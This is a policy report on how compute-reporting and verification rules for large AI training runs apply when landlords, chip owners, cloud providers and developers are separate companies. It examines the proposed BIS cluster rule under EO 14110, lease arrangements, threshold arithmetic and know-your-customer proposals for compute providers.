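# Reporting and verifying large AI training runs when the data-centre operator and the developer are different companies

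## Who controls what in an AI data centre

Reporting rules for AI training require companies to tell an authority who is training a large model and how much computing power the work takes. Verification means checking what they report. Both rely on the fact that training on this scale needs thousands of specialised chips, which somebody has to own, house and supply with electricity. Many proposals for governing advanced AI therefore treat the data centre as the place where a government can find out who is training what. These proposals are simplest to apply when one company owns the building, the chips and the model. Quite often, three or more companies divide these between them, and no single company has all the information the authority requires.

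### Training runs, thresholds and reports

In a training run, a model learns from data by using computing power. The amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and how often the developer reuses the data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies training as the most compute-intensive part of making an AI system. No single machine could complete a large training run in a reasonable time, so developers spread the work over thousands of AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, connected by a fast network into a computing cluster. A large cluster can draw as much power as a city and turns nearly all of it into heat. For this reason, developers train large models almost exclusively in data centres, according to *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023).

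A compute threshold is an amount of FLOP, or a rate of FLOP per second (FLOP/s), above which a duty applies. A cluster that sustains 10^19 FLOP/s for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a cluster half as fast reaches the same total in 200 days. Anyone who knows the number and type of installed chips can work out the rate. Working out the total for a training run requires knowing which machines took part, for how long, and on whose job. Rules also differ on which stages of training count towards the total. In a building that several companies share, the rate and the total may be known to different people, who may have no contact with each other.

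Reporting means giving information to an authority because a rule requires it. Verification means checking whether the report is true, using evidence that the reporter does not wholly control. A developer reports when it declares the size of a run, and the authority begins to verify when it compares that declaration with a landlord's power records or a cloud company's usage logs. An attestation, which is a signed statement by a person or a chip that some fact holds, is not verification on its own. Its reliability is limited by what the signer knows and how hard the statement is to forge. A know-your-customer duty requires a company to establish who a customer is before or while serving it, but does not require the company to measure the customer's run.

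Sastry and colleagues list required reporting by cloud providers and developers as a separate possible policy from technical monitoring of the jobs on the machines. They also say computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". That is plausible for a company with direct access to the machines, but much less obvious for an authority that can only ask the data-centre operator.

### Five layers of control

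Pilz and Heim divide a data centre into the computer hardware and the supporting infrastructure: power supply, cooling, network connections, backup and security. A single company rarely controls all of either part, so reporting rules need a finer division, and five layers are enough.

The bottom layer is the land and the building. Whoever holds them knows who rents the space and has at least some say over who enters the site. The next layer is power and cooling. Electricity comes from the grid or on-site generators and reaches the racks through a substation and a distributor, with batteries and diesel generators as backup. Pilz and Heim estimate that 70 to 90% of the electricity powers the hardware and 10 to 30% the cooling. The company that runs this equipment can read the load in megawatts and can physically switch off the power.

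The third layer is the chips, their servers and the fast network between them. The cluster software is the layer above the chips. It admits users, assigns jobs to machines and records what ran where. An administrator at this level can count the hours each customer's jobs took and can usually stop a job. The top layer is the model, which consists of the code, the data, the trained parameters, and the decisions to start and end a run. Usually only the developer knows that this month's jobs continue the run it began last month.

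The boundaries are not entirely clear-cut. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built its own coordination software to spread work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report by Fortune. The developer therefore owns part of the software layer even where it rents every machine, and each supplier's records cover only the jobs sent to it.

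Clusters also don't correspond one-to-one with buildings. Pilz and Heim point out that a data centre may host several clusters, and Sastry and colleagues use the word for any computing power that can be viewed as one system, even when it is geographically spread out. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI sites through satellite images and permits, counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them.

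This report uses four cases throughout. In case A, the owned campus, one company controls every layer. In case B, a landlord leases a whole building to one tenant, which brings its own hardware. In case C, multi-tenant colocation, several customers install their machines in a building that another company runs. In case D, a landlord leases to a cloud company, which sells a developer the use of its running machines.

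| Layer | A: owned campus | B: building leased whole | C: multi-tenant colocation | D: landlord, cloud, developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Developer | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord |
| Power and cooling | Developer | Landlord or tenant, depending on the lease | Landlord | Landlord or cloud company, depending on the lease |
| Chips | Developer | Tenant | Each tenant, in its own space | Cloud company |
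| Cluster software | Developer | Tenant | Each tenant | Cloud company, in part the developer |
| Model | Developer | Tenant, if it trains | A tenant, or a tenant's customer | Developer |

The table simplifies the row for chips. A lender's special purpose vehicle or a leasing company may own the chips while the tenant runs them. Even a campus owned by the company that uses it can have outside investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that joint ventures or special purpose vehicles are behind some of xAI's data centres and behind Hyperion, a campus that Meta is building.

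### Real sites

Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, used to be a clear example of an owned campus, where Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, trained its own models on its own machines. In May 2026, SpaceX rented all the site's computing power, more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, to Anthropic and moved its own training to the larger Colossus 2, as CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal* reported. By June, Anthropic had also booked capacity in Colossus 2, according to the blogger Simon Willison, and Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI, Cursor (a maker of coding tools) and Anthropic as that site's users.

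Meta's Prometheus is the better example of case A today, since Epoch AI lists Meta as both its owner and its only user. However, "owner" in Epoch's table often means the company with the chips, so the entry is good evidence of who controls the upper layers but weaker evidence of who controls the land. Meta is more likely to control the land too because it leases little of its capacity, with colocation making up about 12%, according to DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026).

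The Colossus 1 deal also shows how little can be inferred from the word "lease". The press described a data-centre lease, but SpaceX's prospectus, as summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, records a cloud services agreement. It covers two clusters at $1.25 billion a month, and either side may cancel on ninety days' notice. SpaceX keeps the processors, so it is the landlord, hardware owner and compute provider (a company that gives others the use of running machines), while Anthropic is the developer. The arrangement resembles case D, except that the landlord and the cloud company are the same, and it has almost nothing in common with case B.

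TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, is an example of case B, in which the whole building is let. Mining companies already had sites with large power connections, and several have converted them for AI. In a July filing, TeraWulf recorded a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 MW at a campus in Kentucky. Cape Fear Advisors count the lease among Anthropic's commitments. Delivery is due across 2027 and 2028, so the contract is current but the machines are not yet running.

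The Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is the best-known example of case D. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user. It names no landlord, though it names an extension at Abilene after Crusoe, a data-centre builder. It is still reasonable to infer that Oracle has a landlord there, because DC Byte finds that Oracle operates entirely or almost entirely in colocation.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a second, messier chain from end to end. Five companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity. Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, rents the buildings from them, and Anthropic takes the data centres from Fluidstack. A separate financing vehicle bought TPUs, Google's own AI chips, with roughly $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. So Fluidstack does not own the hardware, and Anthropic runs hardware that belongs to the financing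 vehicle. A reporting form with a single box for "owner" would get different answers from the companies in this chain.

Arrangements of this kind are likely to spread. Anthropic told investors that it is shifting from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centres and directly leased chips, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. More companies can also be involved. At Helios, another site that Epoch AI tracks, the cloud company CoreWeave is the owner and Microsoft the user. CoreWeave provides its services from 49 data centres and leases essentially all of them, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. If Microsoft resells the capacity, there are three companies between the site and the developer: the landlord, CoreWeave and Microsoft.

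### How much capacity is leased

Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* reports that at the end of 2025 hyperscale companies (the largest cloud and internet firms) had almost 60% of their capacity in data centres they had built and owned, and the rest in leased ones. DC Byte, which covers ten companies, puts only about a third of their capacity in colocation at the same date, but about 44% of the capacity they have committed to or are building. The choice of companies probably explains much of the gap between the two counts.

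Companies differ widely in how much of their capacity is in colocation. DC Byte puts the share at around 40% for Microsoft, 30% for Amazon's cloud arm, 20% for Google and 12% for Meta, but near 100% for CoreWeave, Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. A rule written for companies that own their buildings would therefore fit Meta fairly well but would hardly fit CoreWeave at all.

Synergy Research Group attributes 48% of the world's data-centre capacity to hyperscale companies and a further 20% to other colocation. Combined with the split between owned and leased capacity, these figures imply that roughly two-fifths of the world's capacity is in buildings owned by a company other than the one using it, about the share that Pilz and Heim gave in 2023. Leasing is more common at the newest North American sites. Tenants had already signed for nearly 60% of the more than 35 GW under construction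 there, according to figures from the property firm JLL in GlobeSt's *North American data center vacancy to remain zero for several years* (2026).

None of these figures separates AI data centres from other kinds. The closest evidence on AI covers chips rather than buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing power). The median estimates for December 2025 are about 2.9 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, out of 6.1 million for all five. The error bars are wide, but these estimates suggest that close to half of the computing power at the frontier of AI serves developers that own very little of the hardware they use or the buildings that house it.

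### What leases divide

Contracts differ in how many of the layers the landlord provides. Under a shell-and-core lease, the landlord delivers a sound building and the tenant fits it out. The law firm BCLP describes the technical protocol that usually marks the boundary between the landlord's and tenant's work, including limits on electricity and heat and rules for cabling. Under a turnkey lease, the landlord also does most of the fitting-out. A build-to-suit project follows one client's specification. Under a triple net lease, the tenant pays the building's running costs on top of the rent.

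In a colocation agreement, the customer brings servers and the provider supplies power, cooling, physical security and connectivity, as Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* explains. Large customers lease whole halls ("wholesale") and small ones lease a few racks ("retail"), but the provider does not sell computing in either case. Creative Strategies' *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy* likewise distinguishes leased shells, where the provider supplies only the physical layer, from managed compute, where the provider also supplies and operates the servers.

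The following account of the terms comes mostly from law firms' guides for clients. These guides are good evidence of what the parties bargain over, but not of how often each side wins.

Maintenance is the clearest example of how the division of control between landlord and tenant varies. *Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026) describes three arrangements. In the first, the landlord maintains everything except the tenant's property, which suits a tenant with no experience of running a data centre. In the second, the landlord maintains the structure, building systems and common areas, and the tenant maintains its own premises, sometimes by hiring the landlord's affiliate to do the daily work. In the third, the tenant maintains nearly everything and the landlord keeps only limited rights. Tenants who don't want the landlord involved once the shell is built prefer this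 arrangement. In this text, "facility operator" means the company that runs the building, power, cooling and physical security, which is normally the landlord. Where the tenant runs all of these, the tenant is the facility operator, and the landlord may know very little about the building's daily operation.

Orrick's *Data Centers* (2026) describes a more active landlord, one that keeps detailed maintenance records and, unlike the landlord in a typical triple net lease, provides significant services throughout the term. The guide also describes audits, which check whether the facility's infrastructure, operations and security meet the standards in the lease but do not examine what the tenant computes.

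Access is divided in the same way. In a shared building, the landlord commonly runs the gates, surveillance and biometric locks, while the tenant handles its own cybersecurity. Bishop and Kuschel explain that the security measures exist to keep out unauthorised people, including landlords and their agents. In colocation, however, the provider's staff may handle a customer's machines, because many agreements offer "remote hands", where on-site technicians do physical tasks on request. Morgan Lewis advises the parties to spell out access controls, monitoring protocols and audit rights. The firm also recommends clear bailment language, stating that the provider merely holds goods that belong to someone else, so that a bankruptcy on either side does not trap a customer's chips. Whether the contract also covers attestation or regulatory compliance depends on what the parties negotiate.

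How precisely a landlord records each tenant's power use depends on the contract. Morgan Lewis tells the parties to define the "critical power" allocated to the equipment and to agree whether the customer is billed for reserved capacity or actual use. A provider that bills for reserved capacity does not need fine-grained metering. Falker, of the colocation company Prime Data Centers, describes a triple net arrangement in which the customer pays a base price per kilowatt, a share of the common costs and a monthly charge for the power its equipment consumes. The provider needs fine-grained metering to calculate that last charge. An older sample clause in Mission Critical's *Lease requirements for tenants with data centers* lets the landlord meter the premises separately or "measure electrical usage by survey or any other method" it thinks appropriate. The magazine warns data-centre tenants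 against signing it. A tenant that leases a whole building may deal directly with the electricity company, and the landlord need not see the bill.

Confidentiality is the lease term that most directly affects reporting. Bishop and Kuschel write that tenants often do not want the public to know who they are, and that some set very specific conditions on telling any third party. The effect shows in public data. Epoch AI expects a site called QTS Cedar Rapids to become the largest AI data centre in the world in November 2027, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, but its table leaves the site's owner and user blank. The same two fields are blank for several other sites named after data-centre landlords, including Vantage TX1 and STACK Infrastructure NVA02. Analysts can use satellite images to estimate the size of a building and its cooling plant, but the images do not show who leases it.

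Bargaining power in these negotiations shifts with the market. Leases to AI-first cloud companies have to satisfy lenders, and a property lawyer quoted in Facilities Dive sees this giving landlords more leverage, with fewer termination rights for tenants and more say for landlords over the building shell. Landlords still can't see the machines inside.

### A shared building in numbers

Tenants' loads are confidential, so the multi-tenant example (case C) is an invented colocation building with 100 MW of computing load. Tenant 1, a developer with its own chips, uses 60 MW. Tenant 2, an AI cloud that rents machines to customers, uses 30 MW. Tenant 3 runs ordinary business servers on 10 MW. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads bring total facility power to 20 to 50% above the computing load, so the grid connection would have to supply about 120 to 150 MW.

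This example assumes that Tenants 1 and 2 use H100 chips and that each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of server and network power. Pilz and Heim give 10.2 kW for a standard Nvidia server with eight H100s, or about 1.3 kW per chip, and the network adds a little. CNA's figures for Colossus 1, 300 MW for more than 220,000 processors, come to just under 1.4 kW each. At 1.4 kW per chip, Tenant 1 has about 42,900 chips and Tenant 2 about 21,400. Tenant 3's 10 MW could power about 7,100 chips, but it has none, and an electricity bill would not show the difference.

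This building is modest by the standards of 2026, when Epoch AI puts the computing load of Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could conduct dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. On that basis, Tenant 1 could still conduct one or two. Tenants 1 and 2 have about 64,300 chips between them, but these form at least two clusters, and no training run can use them as one machine unless someone connects the networks. Tenant 2's hall is also a small example of case D, since one developer might rent all 21,400 chips or hundreds of customers might share them, and the landlord's contract is with Tenant 2 either way.

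The conversion from megawatts to chips holds only for the H100, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, 824 MW for about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, work out to roughly 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent. At that efficiency, Tenant 1's 60 MW would power the equivalent of about 74,000 H100s instead of 42,900.

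## Who possesses a computing cluster and must report it

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on AI hardware as well as AI models. The hardware duty applied to companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). They had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if no one used it to train a model.

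President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, so nobody has to file these reports under it today. But anyone who designs a later register will have to decide which company reports a leased cluster, and the order's three verbs do not make that clear.

### How the proposed rule worked

On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, proposed a rule to put the order into practice. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a "covered U.S. person" would email BIS every January, April, July and October about any "applicable activities" planned for the next six months. One such activity was training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The other was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession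 of" a cluster with data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) between its machines and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity". Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise a peak rate that assumes it.

After a notice, BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. It would have 14 days to supply anything missing from its filing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company that had reported once and then had no further applicable activities would confirm this each quarter for seven consecutive quarters, and could then stop filing. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies.

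The order required companies to report the location and computing power of each cluster, but the four topics that BIS had to cover in its questions were all about models: how companies train them, who holds their weights (the trained parameters), how they perform when testers attack them, and other matters of safety and national security. A tenant that owned 60,000 chips but trained nothing would have had little to report under these topics. The list was not exhaustive, so BIS could have added questions about clusters.

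The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a research non-profit, asked BIS to add a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters. Its suggested questions cover the types and numbers of chips, how they are connected, total power use, long-term electricity contracts, and where and how someone could shut the cluster down. MIRI also wanted BIS to ask how use is split between training and inference (running a finished model), and accepted that cluster providers would then need to know what their customers were doing. In a shared building, no single company could answer all of these questions, because the landlord has the electricity contract, the tenant has the chip inventory, and perhaps only the tenant's customer knows what the jobs are for.

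### When machines form one cluster

The order left the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions and supplied a definition to use until then. That definition covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected at over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The proposed rule kept the 10^20 figure, raised the networking speed to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.

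A company could avoid the interim definition by putting half its machines in a second building, so that neither building contained a reportable cluster. Under the proposed rule, a fast link between the buildings would make the two halves one cluster, although a company might argue that a cable between sites is not "data center networking". The proposed rule's drawback is that a landlord can describe the machines in its own building much better than their connections to machines elsewhere.

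Both definitions cover machines that are "transitively connected". If machine 1 is linked to machine 2, and machine 2 to machine 3, then machines 1 and 3 count as connected. The word "transitively" is necessary because no chip in a large cluster has a cable to every other chip. In a colocation building, though, it could cover more than BIS probably intended. Landlords commonly sell cross-connects, cables that join one customer's space to another's. On a literal reading, one fast cross-connect between two tenants would make their separate clusters one, even if no job ever ran across it. The rule contains no test of whether anyone can use the machines together or whether the same company controls them.

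### What the three verbs cover

The rule's definitions section covers "company", "model weights" and "large-scale computing cluster", but not "acquire", "develop" or "possess". It borrows a definition of "knowledge" from the export-control regulations, but none of the reporting paragraphs uses the word. A landlord therefore could not tell whether it would still have to report if it did not know what was in its racks.

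"Acquire", which seems the simplest of the three, is hard to apply because buyers usually buy chips, and chips become a cluster only when someone installs and networks them. The financing vehicle that leases TPUs to Anthropic could argue that it acquired only components. BIS could reply that the vehicle planned for the chips to end up in a cluster, and the rule doesn't clearly support either side.

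"Develop" most naturally means to design and assemble a cluster. But in the property trade, a developer is a company that builds data centres, so a company such as Crusoe might have wondered whether the rule covered it. The definition of a cluster as "computing hardware" is a fairly good reason to think it did not, at least where the company supplied only the building, power and cooling. It is less clear whether the rule covered a contractor that installed and connected the machines.

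"Possess" is the verb that matters most for leased sites, and it could mean at least three things. It could mean having title (legal ownership of the machines), custody (physically holding them) or control (the power to decide what they compute). The following table applies each meaning to the four cases and to a lender's vehicle, assuming every cluster is large enough to report.

| Arrangement | Title | Custody | Control |
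|---|---|---|---|
| A: owned campus | The company | The company | The company |
| B: building leased whole | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| C: multi-tenant colocation | Each tenant | Each tenant, the landlord, or both | Each tenant |
| D: landlord, cloud, developer | Cloud company | Cloud company, perhaps also the landlord | Cloud company, and the developer if it rents the whole cluster |
| Lender's vehicle buys, tenant runs | The vehicle | Tenant | Tenant |

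Cases A and B give the same answer under every meaning of "possess", if the tenant in case B bought its own chips. The entry for custody in case C depends on the contract. A tenant with a locked cage and its own keys has the better claim to custody of its machines. But the contract may also contain the bailment clause that Morgan Lewis recommends. In common law, a bailee (the party holding the goods) normally has possession while the owner keeps title. A clause written to protect the tenant's ownership could therefore make the landlord a possessor. Under the custody reading, the landlord would then have to report hardware it had never counted.

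In case D, the cloud company owns and runs the machines, so it must report on almost any reading of "possess". Whether the developer must also report depends on how much it controls. A customer that rents a few hundred chips by the hour does not possess them in any ordinary sense. Anthropic, as the only customer at Colossus 1, decides what every processor there computes. If possession means control, Anthropic came to possess the site's clusters in May 2026, but if it means legal title, nothing reportable happened that month, because SpaceX still owns all the chips.

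Commentators at the time assumed that the duty fell on whoever had the hardware. In *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the law firm Akin Gump described the rule as covering AI developers and "hardware providers". BIS explained that it wanted to know which US companies "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" the models in question. Defining possession as control fits that purpose best, since a lender's special-purpose company with no staff could not train a model on the chips it owns. Legal ownership is much easier to prove from documents, though, which helps an authority that has to check the reports.

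### Where two companies report, and where none does

The three verbs are alternatives, so two companies may have to report the same machines. If the TPU vehicle acquires a cluster and Anthropic possesses it, both have to notify BIS. At Abilene, Oracle would report as the owner, and OpenAI might report as the company that controls the work. Duplicate reports do little harm if the authority can match them, and the second report is a useful check on the first. Matching is simple when an address has only one cluster. In a colocation building, several clusters share an address, so the authority would need a serial number or other identifier for each, but the proposed rule did not provide for one.

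Missing reports are more serious than duplicates. Suppose that a tenant runs 60,000 H100s in one network, with a peak of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision, and that two financing vehicles each own half the chips. If possession means legal ownership, neither vehicle has a reportable cluster, because each one's chips peak at about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, and the tenant has nothing to report because it owns no chips. All three companies could in good faith file no report, even though the tenant operates a cluster above the threshold.

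Limiting reporting to covered US persons, which the order itself did not do, leaves another gap. The definition includes US citizens, permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. A company formed in the Cayman Islands that owns chips in Texas does not obviously fit the definition. A foreign tenant will often work through a US subsidiary, which would be covered, but a financing vehicle need not. If possession means holding title, the vehicle's chips could then go entirely unreported.

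### The shared building and the 10^20 threshold

The invented building from case C shows how the threshold works in practice. A chip's peak rate depends on precision, which is the number of bits it uses to store each number. At 8-bit precision and without sparsity, an H100 performs at most about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, so the totals are:

- Tenant 1: 42,900 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 8.5 × 10^19
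- Tenant 2: 21,400 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 4.2 × 10^19
- Both together: about 1.27 × 10^20

The two halls together pass the 10^20 threshold, but neither does alone. Since nothing connects them, they do not form a single cluster, and nobody has to report. This holds even for a landlord that counts as possessing every machine in the building, because it possesses two clusters that are each below the threshold.

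The result changes if Tenant 1 rents Tenant 2's whole hall and someone links the networks. The building then contains a reportable cluster of 1.27 × 10^20. Tenant 1 controls the whole cluster, so it must report if possession means control, but it owns only two-thirds and can argue that it need not report if possession means title. The landlord might notice the new cable but would have no reason to know that it created a reportable cluster.

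The rule doesn't specify a numerical precision. At 16 bits, which developers also use for training, an H100 is half as fast, and the two tenants together reach only about 6.4 × 10^19. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format in which the chip can train, but two companies with identical machines could calculate figures that differ by a factor of two. CCIA, which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, and SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, asked BIS for a consistent way of counting and pointed to principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on measuring the computation used in training. Those principles would help with the total for a training run but would not settle how to calculate a cluster's peak rate.

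Newer hardware also reduces the power needed to reach the threshold. At 1.4 kW per H100, a tenant needs about 50,500 chips and 71 MW of computing load to reach it at 8 bits. At the efficiency of the Abilene site, roughly 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent, 40 MW is enough. Tenant 1 could replace its chips and reach about 1.5 × 10^20 while still using 60 MW, so the landlord's power meter would show no change. The whole Abilene site has about a million H100-equivalents, which is about twenty times the threshold. The estimate of zero to 15 companies was for 2024, and BIS expected the number to grow unless it raised the thresholds.

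There is also a case for a lower threshold. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) suggests that 10^19 operations per second might be more appropriate than 10^20. It calculates that a cluster running at 10^20 would complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 11 days, while one running at 10^19 would need about a quarter of a year. Real runs achieve well below the theoretical peak. At 40% of their 8-bit peaks, Tenant 1 would reach 10^26 operations in about 34 days and Tenant 2 in about 68. Either could therefore conduct a reportable training run on a cluster too small to report. A threshold of 10^19, equivalent to about 5,000 H100s or 7 MW, would include both tenants and many other colocation customers.

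### Objections to the rule

Industry groups objected most strongly to the burden of reporting. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. CCIA, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) all divided this by 15 companies and called the result, 333 hours each, too low. That figure is an average that assumes all 15 companies report, although the Chamber described it as the maximum BIS expected per company. With five respondents, the average would be 1,000 hours. None of the three groups offered its own estimate, but the Chamber said a report would require staff who manage the machines, staff who test the models, lawyers, and the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing.

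The Chamber wanted annual reports. CCIA and SIIA would have accepted two a year, and CCIA asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. Other commenters thought quarterly reports were too slow. MIRI proposed that a company whose plans changed mid-quarter tell BIS promptly, for example within a business week. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the research institute IAPS, recommended that BIS be able to request extra reports between the quarterly dates.

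For leased clusters, the case for frequent reports is stronger than the industry groups allowed. Either party to the Colossus 1 agreement can end it on ninety days' notice, so an annual register could list the wrong user for one of the country's largest sites for most of a year. Requiring a short notice whenever a different company takes over a cluster would record such changes and take less work than a full quarterly report.

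A second complaint concerned confidentiality. BIS intended to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which bars publication unless the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. CCIA and the Chamber also wanted an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, while SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether there would be one. CCIA and SIIA objected to sending reports by email, and SIIA preferred a secure portal and isolated storage. MIRI agreed that the information was extremely sensitive but rejected this as a reason for weak reporting, and proposed several tiers of secrecy. MIRI's position seems right. The objection to email is a good one, and BIS could have met it without collecting less information. The secrecy of leases makes secure storage more important, because a list matching tenants to buildings would reveal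 information that many tenants pay their landlords to keep confidential.

The three industry groups also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster that it had already reported. The rule was unclear on this point. The order covered those who "possess" a cluster, which is a continuing state, while the operative text of the Federal Register proposal covered "coming into possession", which happens once. Under a literal reading of the proposal, a company that finished its cluster in 2024 would have had no applicable activity the following year. It would have sent seven quarterly notices to that effect and then stopped reporting, even if the cluster was still running. In its explanation of the rule, however, BIS described companies filing every quarter for as long as they met the requirements, with a simple notice if nothing had changed. CCIA asked for almost the same thing, a short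 confirmation that the cluster was still in operation. If BIS had put this continuing quarterly requirement in the operative text, it would have answered the groups' question and produced a usable register.

None of the three groups asked who possesses a cluster when one company owns it and another uses it. The think tank Center for Data Innovation came closest when it argued, in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, that ownership and possession are unclear for open-source models, which many people may develop together. But it was writing about model weights, not machines.

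The Center mainly argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with little computation may be more dangerous than one trained with a great deal. It wanted thresholds based on performance instead. MIRI conceded much of this. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and noted that later fine-tuning can add abilities with few extra resources. But it argued that computation is still the best measure available and that BIS should update the thresholds regularly. The Center's objection is stronger against the duty to report training runs than against the duty to report clusters, because a cluster has no performance to test until somebody trains or runs a model on it, and operations per second is a reasonable description of what the hardware can do.

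### Registers after the order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing large models, so it did collect some information under the order. Its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, seems never to have been finalized. A tracking website's copy of the proposal lists no final rule. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the revocation of the order the rule relied on.

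Of the comments, the Future of Life Institute's made the most detailed proposal for a register. The institute wanted BIS to register every US cluster large enough to meet the order's interim definition, along with the individual chips inside it. Chip-makers would report large purchases and identify the buyers, owners would report the chips they resold, and developers would report which hardware they had trained on. The institute recognised that the companies that train models often do not own or directly control the chips. Its plan partly suits leased sites, because BIS could compare a developer's report with a chip-maker's sales records without relying on the landlord. But the institute also wanted "data centers (or 'cloud providers')" to report the type and number of chips, as if these were the same companies. In cases B and C the data-centre company is a landlord and may not know how many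 chips its tenants have installed.

Two measures from 2026 partly address the same issue. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips, but only for exported ones. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee passed it and that the Senate's defence bill includes a companion version. KALW's *Governor Newsom signs bundle of data center regulations* (2026) reports that in September California's governor signed a law directing the state's Energy Commission to set up a registry process for data-centre operators. This would register operators rather than clusters. If "operator" means the company that runs the building, the register would include the landlord in case C but not the tenants with the chips.

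The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would cover any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses AI infrastructure and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The operator would report its environmental impacts every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish most of the report. The hypothetical building in case C needs 120 to 150 MW, well above the threshold, but would not have produced a report under the cluster rule. A megawatt threshold counts all the tenants' power use together and makes the operator, which can read the meter, responsible for reporting. But the authority would not learn who owns the chips, or whether Tenant 3 has any.

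The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party's AI policy is still unclear and that the states may move faster than Congress.

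## Whether a data-centre landlord is a compute provider

A register of clusters may miss a developer that owns no chips and rents all its computing power. A second group of proposals would therefore place duties on the companies that sell computing. A company that rents out thousands of AI chips knows whom it bills and can refuse a customer, much as a bank can. A data-centre landlord also bills its customers and controls access to the building, but it sells them no computing. Whether these duties apply to the landlord depends on what counts as "providing" compute.

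### The case for duties on compute providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes rules for compute providers similar to the anti-money-laundering rules that require banks to identify their customers and look more closely at risky ones. The scheme concerns customers whose use of computing power exceeds a threshold, so it would not affect a student renting a few chips. The paper also suggests an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates national rules against money laundering, because customers might otherwise move their work to countries with weaker rules.

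*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expands this one duty into four roles. As a securer, a compute provider protects its premises, hardware and network against theft of models and training data. Many providers already do this well enough to stop opportunistic attackers, but not a hostile state. As a record keeper, a provider records how much computing power each customer uses, and it already collects most of this information for billing. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the work on the machines matches the customer's description. As an enforcer, it slows, limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

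Suppose a developer tells its cloud company that it is training several small models, none large enough to report. The cloud company compares this claim with the developer's usage and alerts the regulator if the two don't match. A later section discusses how much a provider can learn from usage data. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as separate from all four roles. A provider might keep its records to itself until a court orders their release, or a rule might require it to report every large training run.

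They give several reasons for relying on providers. One provider serves many developers, so a regulator has fewer companies to deal with. The few customers that matter can be identified by the size of their accounts, and far fewer companies can supply computing on this scale than run banks. Regulating through providers is also more precise than export controls on chips, because a cloud company can end a customer's access within hours, whereas a government can't easily undo a sale of chips.

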